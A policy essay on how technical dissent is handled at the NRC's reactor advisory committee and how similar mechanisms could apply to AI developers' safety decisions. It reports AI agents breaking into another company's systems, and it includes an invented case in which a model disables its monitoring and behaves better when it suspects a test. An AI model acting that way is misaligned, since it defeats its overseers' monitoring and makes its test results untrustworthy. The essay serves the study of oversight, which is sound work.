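The committee had a different concern about NuScale's steam generators, in which water boils inside long coiled tubes. The flow can become unstable and surge back and forth, which might damage the tubes. The ACRS's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), sent on 24 March, concluded that the company had not yet sufficiently validated the design. The committee also worried that the tubes might wear out too quickly.

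The NRC staff responded to this concern by proposing to leave the structural strength and leak-tightness of the steam generator tubes out of the certification, so that a later applicant would have to prove them. They proposed the same for the design of a shield wall and for possible leaks from a system that samples gas after an accident, which the committee had also criticised. The committee supported all three exclusions. The dilution problem was not excluded, so the formal protection against it was weaker than for the steam generators, although it might have been more dangerous.

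Some members wanted the steam generator work finished before certification. The committee wrote in its July report that its conclusion was "not unanimous", but no member attached signed comments, so outsiders cannot tell how many members disagreed or who they were.

The members also disagreed about a milder kind of restart, unrelated to dilution. If the most powerful control rod stuck outside the core near the end of a fuel cycle, the reactor could slowly return to at most 2% of full power after a day or two. An NRC design rule did not allow this, so NuScale needed an exemption. The company's analysis of a return to power was on the agenda for a subcommittee meeting in early March (NuScale, *Resolution of Chapter 15 Phase 2 Open Items*, 2020). Most members accepted the exemption because the risk was tiny. Others thought NuScale should have improved the design, but all the members agreed that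 the exemption should not become a precedent.

The 2020 concern about the steam generator carried over to NuScale's next design, and it does not seem to have been a mere formality. The NRC (2022) still listed the flow oscillations among the challenging issues when it assessed NuScale's preparations for its next application. NuScale generated new test data that year, which the NRC staff considered necessary before they could review the company's method for predicting the oscillations. An NRC transcript shows that the committee later made the oscillations a focus of its review of the newer design, the US460.

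### Rules and restarts

Letters about regulations are harder to assess than letters about reactors. Part 53 is a set of NRC rules for licensing advanced reactors. The committee wrote about it on 21 October 2020 and the staff answered on 24 November, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) 2020 Letter Reports*. Less than three weeks before its Part 53 letter, the committee had sent another on what the agency could learn about future advanced reactors from the committee's recent reviews.

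The ACRS had been advising on this subject since at least 2004, when it wrote in April about policy for reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant and in December about a licensing framework that would suit any technology. The staff, the industry and the committee had all worked on the idea over 16 years, so it makes little sense to credit one letter. To show that a particular letter mattered, someone would have to find wording that the staff changed afterwards and rule out that they changed it because others had asked for the same thing.

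The committee can discuss an issue without writing a letter, as it did with the proposed restart of Palisades, a plant in Michigan. The plant closed in May 2022, and its new owner, Holtec, wants to reopen it. Many of the tubes in its steam generators have cracked. The committee discussed the restart at a subcommittee meeting on 21 August 2025 and a full committee meeting on 3 September.

Arnie Gundersen, an expert witness for groups opposed to the restart, had five minutes to speak at the first meeting. In Beyond Nuclear's *An Open Letter to The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2025), he complained that Holtec's detailed tube inspections from 2024 and 2025 were not public. But at the September meeting, the NRC staff told the committee that the company had put about 3,000 metal sleeves into some 700 tubes since May. Gundersen used this figure to argue that the damage was probably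 getting worse. He may be wrong, since a company can also install sleeves as a precaution, but without the meeting he would have had much less information.

Gundersen also praised the committee for "refusing to allow" a relaxation of the rules on pumps at boiling water reactors about 20 years earlier. The committee can only advise, so if the staff and the company did give way, it must have persuaded them or made it embarrassing for them to continue.

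The committee's letters on Kemmerer and Clinch River are closer to the normal pattern. They supported the permits but listed concerns to address later. We will not know whether those lists changed anything until the companies apply for operating licences.

### How often do the staff accept the committee's advice?

The NRC's index for 2020 has 28 entries, 11 of them about NuScale. The staff answered 20 of the 28, counting each entry once and any dated reply as an answer, regardless of content. Two entries needed no response, and the other six are blank. The staff were reasonably prompt, replying in 14 to 41 days, with a median of 31.

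The committee used to write more. It produced 47 reports in 1996, according to the NRC's *A compilation of reports of the Advisory Committee on reactor safeguards* (1997), and another 47 in 2004. But these totals include some minor items, such as a 2004 memorandum about the committee's decision not to review some small corrections to regulatory guides.

The index does not show whether the staff agreed with the committee or whether any members added comments, so someone would have to read each letter alongside its reply to find out. The NRC's *NuScale Area of Focus* (2020), the staff's reply to the letter of 1 June, shows that the measured rate of agreement would depend heavily on the counting rule. In the table below, "accepted" means that the staff agreed with all of a point or promised what it asked for. "Partly accepted" means that they agreed with some of it or left the work to a later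 applicant.

| The committee's point, 1 June 2020 | The staff's answer, 1 July 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The application contains the required risk assessment | Agreed | Accepted |
| The assessment is adequate for now, but its findings are not final | Agreed about its purpose and would keep evaluating the findings | Partly accepted |
| Someone must decide whether the assessment should include dilution | Would ensure that it reflected NuScale's solution | Accepted |
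| NuScale has not substantiated its large safety margins | Would keep evaluating | Neither accepted nor declined |
| Several other risks need more work during licensing | A later applicant would confirm the assumptions | Partly accepted |
| The committee cannot judge the design until dilution is resolved | Acknowledged the committee's "viewpoint" | Neither accepted nor declined |

On this count, the staff accepted two points, partly accepted two, and avoided a clear answer on the other two. They did not openly reject any. But the only point they accepted without further work was that NuScale had included a document the rules required.

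The third point is also less of a success than it looks. By the end of July, the staff had decided that NuScale did not need to add dilution accidents to its risk assessment, because they expected no core damage. The committee had asked the staff to decide this, but it disagreed with their decision. Someone who read only the staff's reply would count this as agreement.

Counting can also understate how useful the committee is. In February 2004 it agreed that the staff should approve a computer program for analysing pipe breaks in the ESBWR, a new boiling water reactor, but it listed nine matters that needed attention when the designer used the program in its application for certification. For example, the predicted leakage from one type of valve was much lower than experience with existing valves suggested. If the designer later corrected that estimate, the letter was useful, but a simple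 count would still treat it as an endorsement that changed nothing.

A count of letters would also miss problems that a company fixes after a difficult meeting. A history of the committee in the NRC's files describes its direct contact with the staff and industry, and its public meetings since 1973, as important sources of influence. NuScale filed its error report about two months before the committee's first letter on the downcomer problem, so anyone who started with the letters would have concluded that the company had already found the mistake by itself.

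The staff could easily make the official replies more informative. They should say whether they agree, partly agree or disagree with each recommendation, not just that they "acknowledge" it, and they could give a date for any work they promise.

### Does the committee duplicate the staff's work or defer to it?

Some people interviewed for the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's 2023 study thought the committee repeated work that the staff could do just as well. The NuScale review gives this view some support. The committee listed 40 subcommittee and full-committee meetings on the design between March 2016 and July 2020, many of them on individual technical reports. The Breakthrough Institute's *Lessons from NuScale's Design Certification Process* criticised the whole review, which took five years and involved a 12,000-page application, although the design was a simplified version of a familiar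 type of reactor.

The same review is also the best evidence against the complaint. The staff had finished an evaluation with no open items, and a part-time committee then helped expose an error that led to a design change. By then, the committee had stopped giving every chapter equal attention and had started to look at how the parts of the reactor worked together. This suggests that a narrower review can be better, provided that the members choose what to concentrate on.

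The opposite complaint is that the committee gives in too easily. Some of its own members thought it had done so on the steam generators, because they wanted NuScale to finish the work before approval. The committee also advised the NRC to approve the design while still doubting that the staff had dealt with the dilution problem properly. Supporting an application while listing serious reservations is a bad habit, because the staff can act on the support and merely acknowledge the reservations.

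Most applications should pass, because the staff and the company have usually spent years fixing problems by the time an application reaches the full committee. I would therefore not conclude from the number of endorsements that the committee is too deferential. The NuScale letters are a better test because the committee believed it had found a possible route to core damage. It should have asked the NRC to leave recovery from dilution out of the certification, as the staff had done for the steam generators, so that the next applicant would have had to prove that recovery was safe.

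## What can someone who disputes an AI safety decision do today?

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI can report a safety concern anonymously, and both companies promise not to punish them for it. But neither company's main policy on such reports gives them a right to a written technical answer or an appeal. Outside evaluators can sometimes publish their disagreement, on terms they have agreed with the developer. A government reviewer in the United States has fewer options, because no federal agency has to approve a model before its release.

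### Who decides that a model is safe enough?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from the company's Claude models. Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which explains how its models could cause a catastrophe, what the company has done about it, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk.

Staff specialists draft the report, and colleagues comment on gaps and weak reasoning. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. They then send the report, their decision and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

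A critic's comments should therefore reach people who can overrule the executives. But nobody has to reply to the comments, and the board normally sees them only after the executives have decided. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

Many releases also fall between Risk Reports, so an employee who objects to a particular launch may have no draft Risk Report to comment on. Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, Anthropic has 30 days from recognising this to publish an analysis.

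At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model's dangerous capabilities and its safeguards. It can recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. The board can reverse the decision. The company's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms.

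The framework does require OpenAI to document the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information. Without these provisions, a potential objector might not know what the company had decided or why.

OpenAI's arrangements have been changing since July 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, said the company had also dissolved its Preparedness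 team and given the team's work to other groups.

In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and again before outsiders can use it. It said the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework required the group to review every covered deployment, so the new wording could reflect a weaker rule or loose phrasing in a blog post.

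The same post mentioned that OpenAI had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. We can't tell from this whether one employee's objection could also delay a model.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules, is less prominent but may help objectors more. It commits the company to recording why it considers a model's risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. If one of those conditions arose, an employee could ask the company to reopen the decision without having to show that it was originally wrong. But the employee would need to see the record, and the framework does not give every employee access to it.

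### How can an employee object?

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats misconduct complaints very differently from AI safety concerns. Someone who reports misconduct should hear back within two business days and should normally get an update within 30 days. The company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to a suitable team, which gathers documents and interviews people if the allegation is credible.

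A safety concern goes to the Compliance team, which consults experts on the subject. They assess whether the right people have made the decision, or are about to make it, with enough information. If they conclude that this is the case, the review can end there. Otherwise, they can take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The employee hears when the review is over, but the policy sets no deadline for the review and provides no appeal.

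OpenAI acknowledges that this process is not a formal investigation and tells staff that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is true, and a company can't reopen every decision that somebody dislikes. But if an engineer thinks a test failed to detect a dangerous capability, Compliance could confirm that senior managers had heard the argument and close the case without anyone checking whether the engineer was right.

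OpenAI counts intentionally breaking a safety policy as misconduct, which gets a more thorough process than a safety concern. It lists other failures to follow the Preparedness Framework as safety concerns. A skipped test could therefore lead to an investigation or a much lighter review, depending on what the manager intended, which the engineer will rarely be able to prove.

Anthropic's formal channel is for reports that the company has not complied with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees can report anonymously and choose who receives the report. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct substantiated problems in proportion to their seriousness, and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, substantiated or not, and must be told promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

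Anthropic staff can send a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also helps approve the risk assessments and interprets the policy. To address this conflict of interest, Anthropic lets staff instead choose an executive who does not report to the officer, and a board member must be among the recipients when the complaint is about the officer's own conduct. The policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves the same assessments.

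The bigger problem is that a risk assessment can follow every procedure and still be wrong. Anthropic's (2026) list of policy changes includes a 2024 review in which the company found that it had finished some evaluations three days late and left basic techniques out of others. A compliance process can catch lapses like these. But in February 2026 Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. It had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, and an employee who disagreed would have had a hard time describing that conclusion as a violation.

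The current policy makes this harder still. For future risks, it mostly relies on developers to argue strongly for safety rather than adopt a fixed list of controls. Anthropic found such lists too rigid, which is reasonable in a field that changes this quickly. But, as in reactor licensing, it is easier to prove that a required control is missing than that an argument is weak. An outside firm checks compliance about once a year, but Anthropic limits that review to procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes".

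Employees can also raise a technical disagreement by commenting on a draft Risk Report. Under a change Anthropic published in March 2026, they can also ask informally about a possible violation. The company shares the final report with its staff, but in July it stopped giving the completely unredacted version to everyone with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now receive that version, and the rest get one with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some of the information was both important to the risk assessment and highly sensitive. The restriction may be necessary for security, but it leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake in the most sensitive parts.

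Neither company commits to publishing employees' objections or its answers to them. Anthropic may give public notice of a serious violation, but does not have to.

### Can an employee tell someone outside?

Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI (2026) lets its staff go to government agencies but forbids them to reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. This is a serious restriction because evidence that a model is dangerous will often include confidential test results or training details.

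The outside authorities named in OpenAI's policy include regulators, law enforcement agencies and Congress, but not independent evaluators, the organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities or behaviour. An employee who shares evidence with an evaluator is therefore less clearly covered by the policy than one who calls the California attorney general.

People may already have lost their jobs over this distinction. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). The company said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to working with evaluators.

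Nobody outside the company can yet tell who is right. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. If many of them feel this way, the dismissals could discourage objections even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing people. The company could reduce the damage by stating clearly what employees may tell an evaluator and whether a manager has to approve it first.

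### What can an outside evaluator do?

Anthropic has two arrangements for outsiders. One is external review of its Risk Reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy requires a review only if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and must approve the reviewer.

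Reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed. They must say whether they disagree with any of its main claims and whether Anthropic was right to withhold the material it kept from the public. Anthropic asks them to publish their findings. They can't reveal confidential information such as a model's size or architecture, but they are otherwise free to criticise the report or the company's conduct.

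This is a strong right to publish, but the review starts late. The reviewer receives the report after the executives have approved it, at about the same time as the board and the trust, and then has 30 days to comment. Anthropic would like to complete reviews before the board considers a report, but has not promised to. It also has no duty to publish a reply.

This approach has had at least one useful trial. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, along with critiques by its own stress-testing team and by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Both critics accepted the overall risk estimate but questioned some of the evidence and reasoning. A company that publishes only its conclusion can easily leave out such disagreements, which give later reviewers specific points to check.

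An evaluator who thinks Anthropic has broken its policy may also be able to use the employees' reporting channel. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, concluded from an earlier version of the rules that the channel seemed open to research partners and evaluation organisations.

The second, more ambitious arrangement is to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do this in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch training, talk to staff and follow a problem over several months, instead of testing a finished model for a few days. Later that month, six technology companies signed a White House document containing a voluntary promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI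 model is safe* (2026).

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies already have a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. They are right, because a firm that helps to sell Claude has an obvious reason to avoid a public dispute about whether Claude is safe, even if its staff do honest work.

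Anthropic's rules for reviewing Risk Reports are stricter, since they bar any organisation with a financial interest in the company. The simplest solution would be to apply the same rule to embedded evaluators. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs. This would help, but small nonprofits may struggle to afford it.

OpenAI made better choices. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo is sending six people for four months to test four claims:

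- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not provoke such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Specific claims like these are much easier to check than a general statement that a model is safe. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include any questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can conclude.

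The rule about conversations with employees is more worrying. Apollo can't publish information from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If a researcher said that managers had ignored a bad test result, and no document proved it, OpenAI could decline to confirm the account. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions. It's fair to check what employees say, because they can be mistaken, but this rule gives that job to the company under examination.

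thezvi welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge, which was for access like an employee's. OpenAI is giving each evaluator the access that it thinks the particular assessment needs. This could work well for Apollo's four claims, but it makes it harder to discover a problem that nobody thought to look for.

Even with full access, an evaluator who disagrees with the developer about how a model will behave among millions of users may have no experiment that can settle the question before release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings of the test.

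### What does the law add?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, a frontier developer may not punish them for reporting it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The act also protects them if they report that the developer has violated it. An engineer on an unrelated team would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

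The act also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. They must update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation and the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This is more than OpenAI's policy promises someone with a safety concern. But the act does not require that a technically qualified person judge whether the employee is right, or that the company delay a release in the meantime.

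The EU's AI Act applies the bloc's existing whistleblower directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive requires whoever receives a report to follow it up and give the employee feedback, normally within three months. People can also report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models.

The European rules cover more people than SB 53. The appendix to OpenAI's policy lists contractors, suppliers and former employees among those protected, so an outside evaluator might qualify. According to the appendix, the law may also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger. However, the channel is for reporting breaches of the law, and a developer can underestimate a risk without breaking the law.

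In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would prohibit retaliation nationwide, which would improve protection for employees outside California. It would not require anyone to resolve the underlying technical dispute. That limit is reasonable, because a court can judge whether a company dismissed someone for speaking up far more easily than whether a model will try to deceive its users.

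A government reviewer's options depend mostly on where they work. In the United States, an official who tests a model can tell the company that it is unsafe, and OpenAI says it uses feedback from the US government "where appropriate". But the official has no permit to withhold and no draft approval to refuse to sign, so there is no government decision to formally dissent from. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the industry, according to Tom's Guide, but it is investigating companies, and the inquiry doesn't give reviewers a way to contest a release.

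European officials have more power. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and, if it finds a serious risk, require the developer to reduce it or restrict the model. A scientific panel of independent experts can formally alert the office if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk across the EU. The office does not have to agree, but this is the only one of these channels in which an independent technical objection goes to a public body that can restrict a model.

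| Channel | Does the objection reach someone with the power to act? | Does anyone have to judge it on its merits? | Can the decision change if the objector is right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on an Anthropic Risk Report | Yes: the executives, then the board | No individual reply required | Yes; comments arrive before the executives decide |
| Anthropic noncompliance report | Yes; the board gets quarterly updates | Only whether the company followed its policy | Yes, for a proven violation |
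| OpenAI safety concern | Only if Compliance escalates it | No; the review mainly checks who decided and what they knew | Yes, but with no deadline and no pause |
| External review of an Anthropic Risk Report | Yes, and the public normally sees it | The reviewer judges Anthropic's claims; Anthropic need not reply | Probably only after the executives have approved it |
| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI | Yes, and Apollo publishes reports | Apollo judges four specific claims | Yes, but OpenAI decides |
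| SB 53 | Yes: officers and directors, or the attorney general | No technical review required | The act does not delay the release |
| EU whistleblower channel | Yes, including the AI Office | Follow-up required, but only on possible breaches | Yes, if the AI Office uses its powers |
| US government reviewer | The reviewer can tell the developer | No | Only if the developer agrees |

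## Which parts of the NRC's design would work for AI?

An AI developer could adopt two of the NRC's practices within weeks, letting staff withhold their signatures and giving written technical replies, since neither needs a new law. The appeal and the outside committee would probably improve safety more, but only if someone independent of the developer runs them. That is hard to arrange in the United States while developers don't need a federal agency's approval to release a model.

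People who apply lessons from nuclear regulation to AI seem to have paid little attention to staff dissent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the nuclear field. Those on domestic safety regulation cover risk management, oversight bodies, liability and incident reporting, and the review mentions no proposal for anything like a non-concurrence or a DPO. The suggestions below about who should run each feature are therefore inferences from the NRC's record, except where a source is named.

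### A signature that a reviewer can withhold

A manager can easily mistake a specialist's silence for agreement. The NRC reduces this risk by giving reviewers a formal "right not to concur".

For AI, the developer has to run the sign-off step because outsiders rarely see drafts of the safety case. The developer would need to name a reviewer for each part of the safety case and for the argument as a whole, and to record any refusal to sign. A regulator could ask for the signatures along with the safety case, and an auditor could check that the people who ran the tests were among the named reviewers.

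The NRC does not let contractors file a non-concurrence, and AI developers shouldn't copy this restriction. Outside evaluators produce some of the evidence in AI safety cases, so they should be able to refuse to sign a description of their own results.

This feature fails if managers can choose reviewers who will agree with them. The NRC forbids managers from removing a reviewer from the list to prevent a formal objection, but motives are hard to prove. An AI developer could avoid most of this problem by finalizing the list before the test results come in.

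The timing of the signature matters too, because by the time a company drafts a release decision, it has already spent a great deal on the model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers should first have to notify the government of planned training runs for frontier models. Later they might have to submit a risk assessment before each run, and eventually get a regulator's approval, as companies already do for rocket launches. A reviewer could then object before the model was trained.

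### A written answer to the argument

The written technical reply is the easiest part of the NRC's design to copy, and it fills the clearest gap in the AI companies' own channels for raising concerns. At OpenAI, the Compliance team can close a safety concern once it has confirmed that the right people knew about it. A written technical reply would force someone to say whether the concern was correct.

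The developer would need a specialist with time to write the reply and a filing system where later reviewers could find it. The NRC keeps DPO case files for 30 years. An AI developer should keep its files for at least as long as it uses the disputed test, because it will probably use the same test on its next model.

The main danger is a reply to a dissent like the one Michael Peck got over Diablo Canyon, which mostly defended management's approach instead of judging his claims one by one. A verdict on each claim would help. If a claim is unresolved, the reply's writer should state what evidence would settle it and who will collect that evidence. An auditor could read a sample of these replies each year.

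The risk of lawsuits may also discourage written dissent. A memo admitting that a safety test was weak could become evidence, which gives managers a reason to settle disputes in conversation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that AI governance should reward genuine engagement with emerging risks over superficial compliance with procedures. Courts or regulators could do that by treating a documented and properly answered objection as a sign of care.

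### A panel that includes the objector's choice

A panel helps when the managers who made a decision would otherwise be the only ones to judge it. An objector who suggested one of its members may also find it easier to accept losing.

Suitable panel members are hard to find. The NRC failed to find a staff panel acceptable to Joram Hopenfeld for the steam generator dispute. Few AI companies have many specialists in, say, testing whether a model would sabotage its users, and most of those specialists may have worked on the disputed test. AI company employees also often own shares in their employer, so even a colleague from an unrelated team could lose money if a release is delayed.

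At least one panel member should therefore come from outside the company. An evaluation organisation or a regulator could keep a list of specialists who have already signed confidentiality agreements and declared their financial interests. Specialists from rival developers would know the subject best, but a company would be reluctant to show them its unreleased model.

Some works in Hatz's review propose dividing oversight between public and private bodies. Private auditors would check a developer's governance and security under public supervision, while a public body would handle the evaluations most critical to safety. Staff dissents could be divided the same way. A private auditor could decide whether a company had skipped a required test, and the public body would supply panel members for disputes about whether the test worked.

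### An appeal above the responsible manager

An objector needs an appeal most when a panel has agreed with them but a manager has overruled the panel. At the NRC, that appeal goes to the Executive Director for Operations, who is under the same deadlines as the manager. At an AI company, it would go to the chief executive, who has often already approved the release.

The appeal should therefore go to a committee of the board or, at Anthropic, to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors may not understand the technical dispute well, so they would need the panel's report and an adviser of their own. They would also need the power to restrict a model while they consider the case, because otherwise a company could make the appeal pointless by delaying it.

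If a regulator with enough authority existed, it would be a better place for the final appeal. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) uses the NRC, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration to illustrate how the government could license frontier AI. A developer would have to make a safety case before beginning development. The article argues that the procedures would give an aggrieved developer sufficient legal safeguards. An employee who thinks the regulator has approved an unsafe model would also need a right of appeal, which the drafters of such a law could easily forget.

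### An outside committee that publishes letters

A standing committee can notice problems that the developer's staff and managers have both missed, and check later whether anyone fixed them. It needs early access to the evidence and the right to choose its subjects. One committee for all the large developers would be better than one for each, because there are few experts without a financial interest and a shared committee could compare how companies handle the same risk.

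A developer should not run this committee, since the developer could replace members who caused trouble. A regulator could run it, but the ACRS's recent history is a reason to limit the regulator's control. A bill in Congress would go further than the existing limits on the ACRS by having the committee review an application only if the NRC decided that it should, according to *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office. The office argues that treating every application alike could delay the committee's work on new technologies.

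The committee may not need to review the tenth copy of a reactor, but if the NRC decides which reviews are needed, it also decides when the committee can check the NRC's own judgement. For AI, it would be better to limit the number of reviews each year and let the committee's members choose which models to examine.

The committee should publish its letters, and comments added by individual members would probably matter even more than they do at the NRC. AI researchers disagree about basic questions, such as how likely a model is to deceive its developers, so a committee that had to agree on every sentence would say very little.

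Secrecy is the biggest difficulty with the letters. Some details would help people misuse a model or copy it, and publishing a test can spoil it, because later models may see it in training. The committee should send a full version to the board and any regulator, publish a shorter one, and say in public whether the omitted material would change a reader's conclusions. If the developer controls the redactions, it will be tempted to remove whatever is embarrassing.

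The developer should then have to publish a response by a fixed date, saying whether it agrees or disagrees with each recommendation. Merely acknowledging a recommendation, as the NRC staff sometimes did over NuScale, should not be enough. The committee could begin its next letter to the developer by listing any promises the developer had not kept.

### An invented case: did the model know it was a test?

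The following case and its numbers are invented. A developer wants to release a model that can work unsupervised for hours. The developer's safety case claims that the model will disable its monitoring less than 1% of the time when it has the chance. In 2,000 simulated tasks, it did so nine times, or 0.45%.

A reviewer reads the model's written reasoning. In 1,400 of the tasks, the model remarked that it might be in a test, and it behaved well in all of them. All nine failures came from the other 600 tasks, a rate of 1.5%. She concludes that the model behaves better when it suspects a test, so the overall failure rate of 0.45% is a poor guide to ordinary use.

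Her managers reasonably reply that nine failures in 600 tasks are not many. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7% to 2.8%, so the true rate could still be below 1%. Those tasks may also have been more tempting. The reviewer answers that the model might have recognised some of them as tests without writing it down, in which case even 1.5% could be too low.

**Non-concurrence.** She refuses to sign the section on testing. A coordinator gets her to agree that the question is whether the evidence supports a failure rate below 1% in ordinary use. The approver, who runs the division that built the model, has his staff remove the obvious clues from 500 tasks and rerun them, which takes three days. The model fails five of them, a rate of exactly 1%.

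He changes the safety case to state a rate below 1% "in the original tests", adds some monitoring and releases the model. The new sentence is true, but it no longer supports the release. A rule requiring him to mark her claim as correct, incorrect or unresolved would have made this harder.

**The DPO panel.** The safety case is now the company's established position, so she can challenge it. Her nominee, an outside evaluator, joins two employees from other divisions on the panel. They find that the model recognised many of the tests and that the combined rate was misleading. They can't tell whether recognising a test caused the better behaviour. They recommend running new tests based on records of real use, and barring the model from unsupervised work until the results are in. The division head orders the tests but keeps the model available for unsupervised work.

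The appeal goes to the board's safety committee because the chief executive approved the release. The directors limit the model to supervised tasks for the six weeks that the new tests will take, without trying to settle the technical question.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can impose or lift such a limit in an afternoon, which is much easier than shutting down a reactor. But if the developer had already published the model's weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, the ruling would have come too late. Hatz notes that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel.

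The outside committee takes up the broader question of how any developer should use tests that a model may recognise. In its letter, the committee recommends that developers report results separately for tasks in which the model remarked on being tested. One member adds comments warning that developers might then train models to stop making such remarks, which would hide the problem. The developer publicly accepts the recommendation, and the committee checks the developer's next safety case.

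The reviewer never proves that the model is dangerous. The temporary restriction helps her most, and the NRC's DPO rules would not have given her one. She also needed access to the model's reasoning. A company that limited that access to the testing team could have prevented the dispute without breaking any rule about dissent.

### Could the process keep up with new models?

| Process | Business days | Weeks |
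|---|---|---|
| DPO, 2023 goal | 135 | 27 |
| DPO appeal, 2023 goal | 77 | About 15 |
| DPO and appeal together | 212 | About 42 |
| Non-concurrence, 2026 target | 11 to 15 | 2 to 3 |
| DPO, 2026 target | 11 to 21 | 2 to 4 |
| DPO at the 2026 target, appeal at the 2023 goal | 88 to 98 | About 18 to 20 |

The older goals are far too slow for AI. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and releases many models in between, so an objector who waited 42 weeks would see at least one new Risk Report and probably several new models. The company might have withdrawn the disputed model by then.

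The 2026 targets fit much better. A three-week non-concurrence could finish before a release if the reviewer saw the evidence early enough. The longest DPO target, 21 business days, is about the same as the 30 days Anthropic gives outside reviewers of a Risk Report. But Nuclear News reported no new target for appeals. If the old one still applies, a full case could take about 20 weeks, not counting the time the employee has to file the appeal.

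An AI company could also save time on the manager's decision, since a manager who cares about the answer can read a panel report in a week. The NRC's 2023 timetable allowed 135 business days, with up to 10 each for screening, attempting a quick settlement and choosing the panel, 75 for the panel to write its report, and 30 for the manager to decide. The whole process is now supposed to take less time than the manager alone had then.

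AI panels may also be able to collect evidence faster. Engineers have to build an experiment to learn how a steam generator tube fails, whereas a developer can often rerun a set of simulated tasks in days. Designing a test that the model won't recognise as a test could take much longer, and nobody can promise to do it in 21 business days. The warning in the NRC's 2023 directive that the programme "should not result in a schedule-driven process" applies to such cases.

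Two timetables would make sense. An objection to a particular release needs an answer within two or three weeks, with the release on hold in the meantime. Answering an objection to a test method can take several months, because the company will keep using the method after it has replaced the model. The four months planned for Apollo's assessment at OpenAI seem about right for this second kind of objection.

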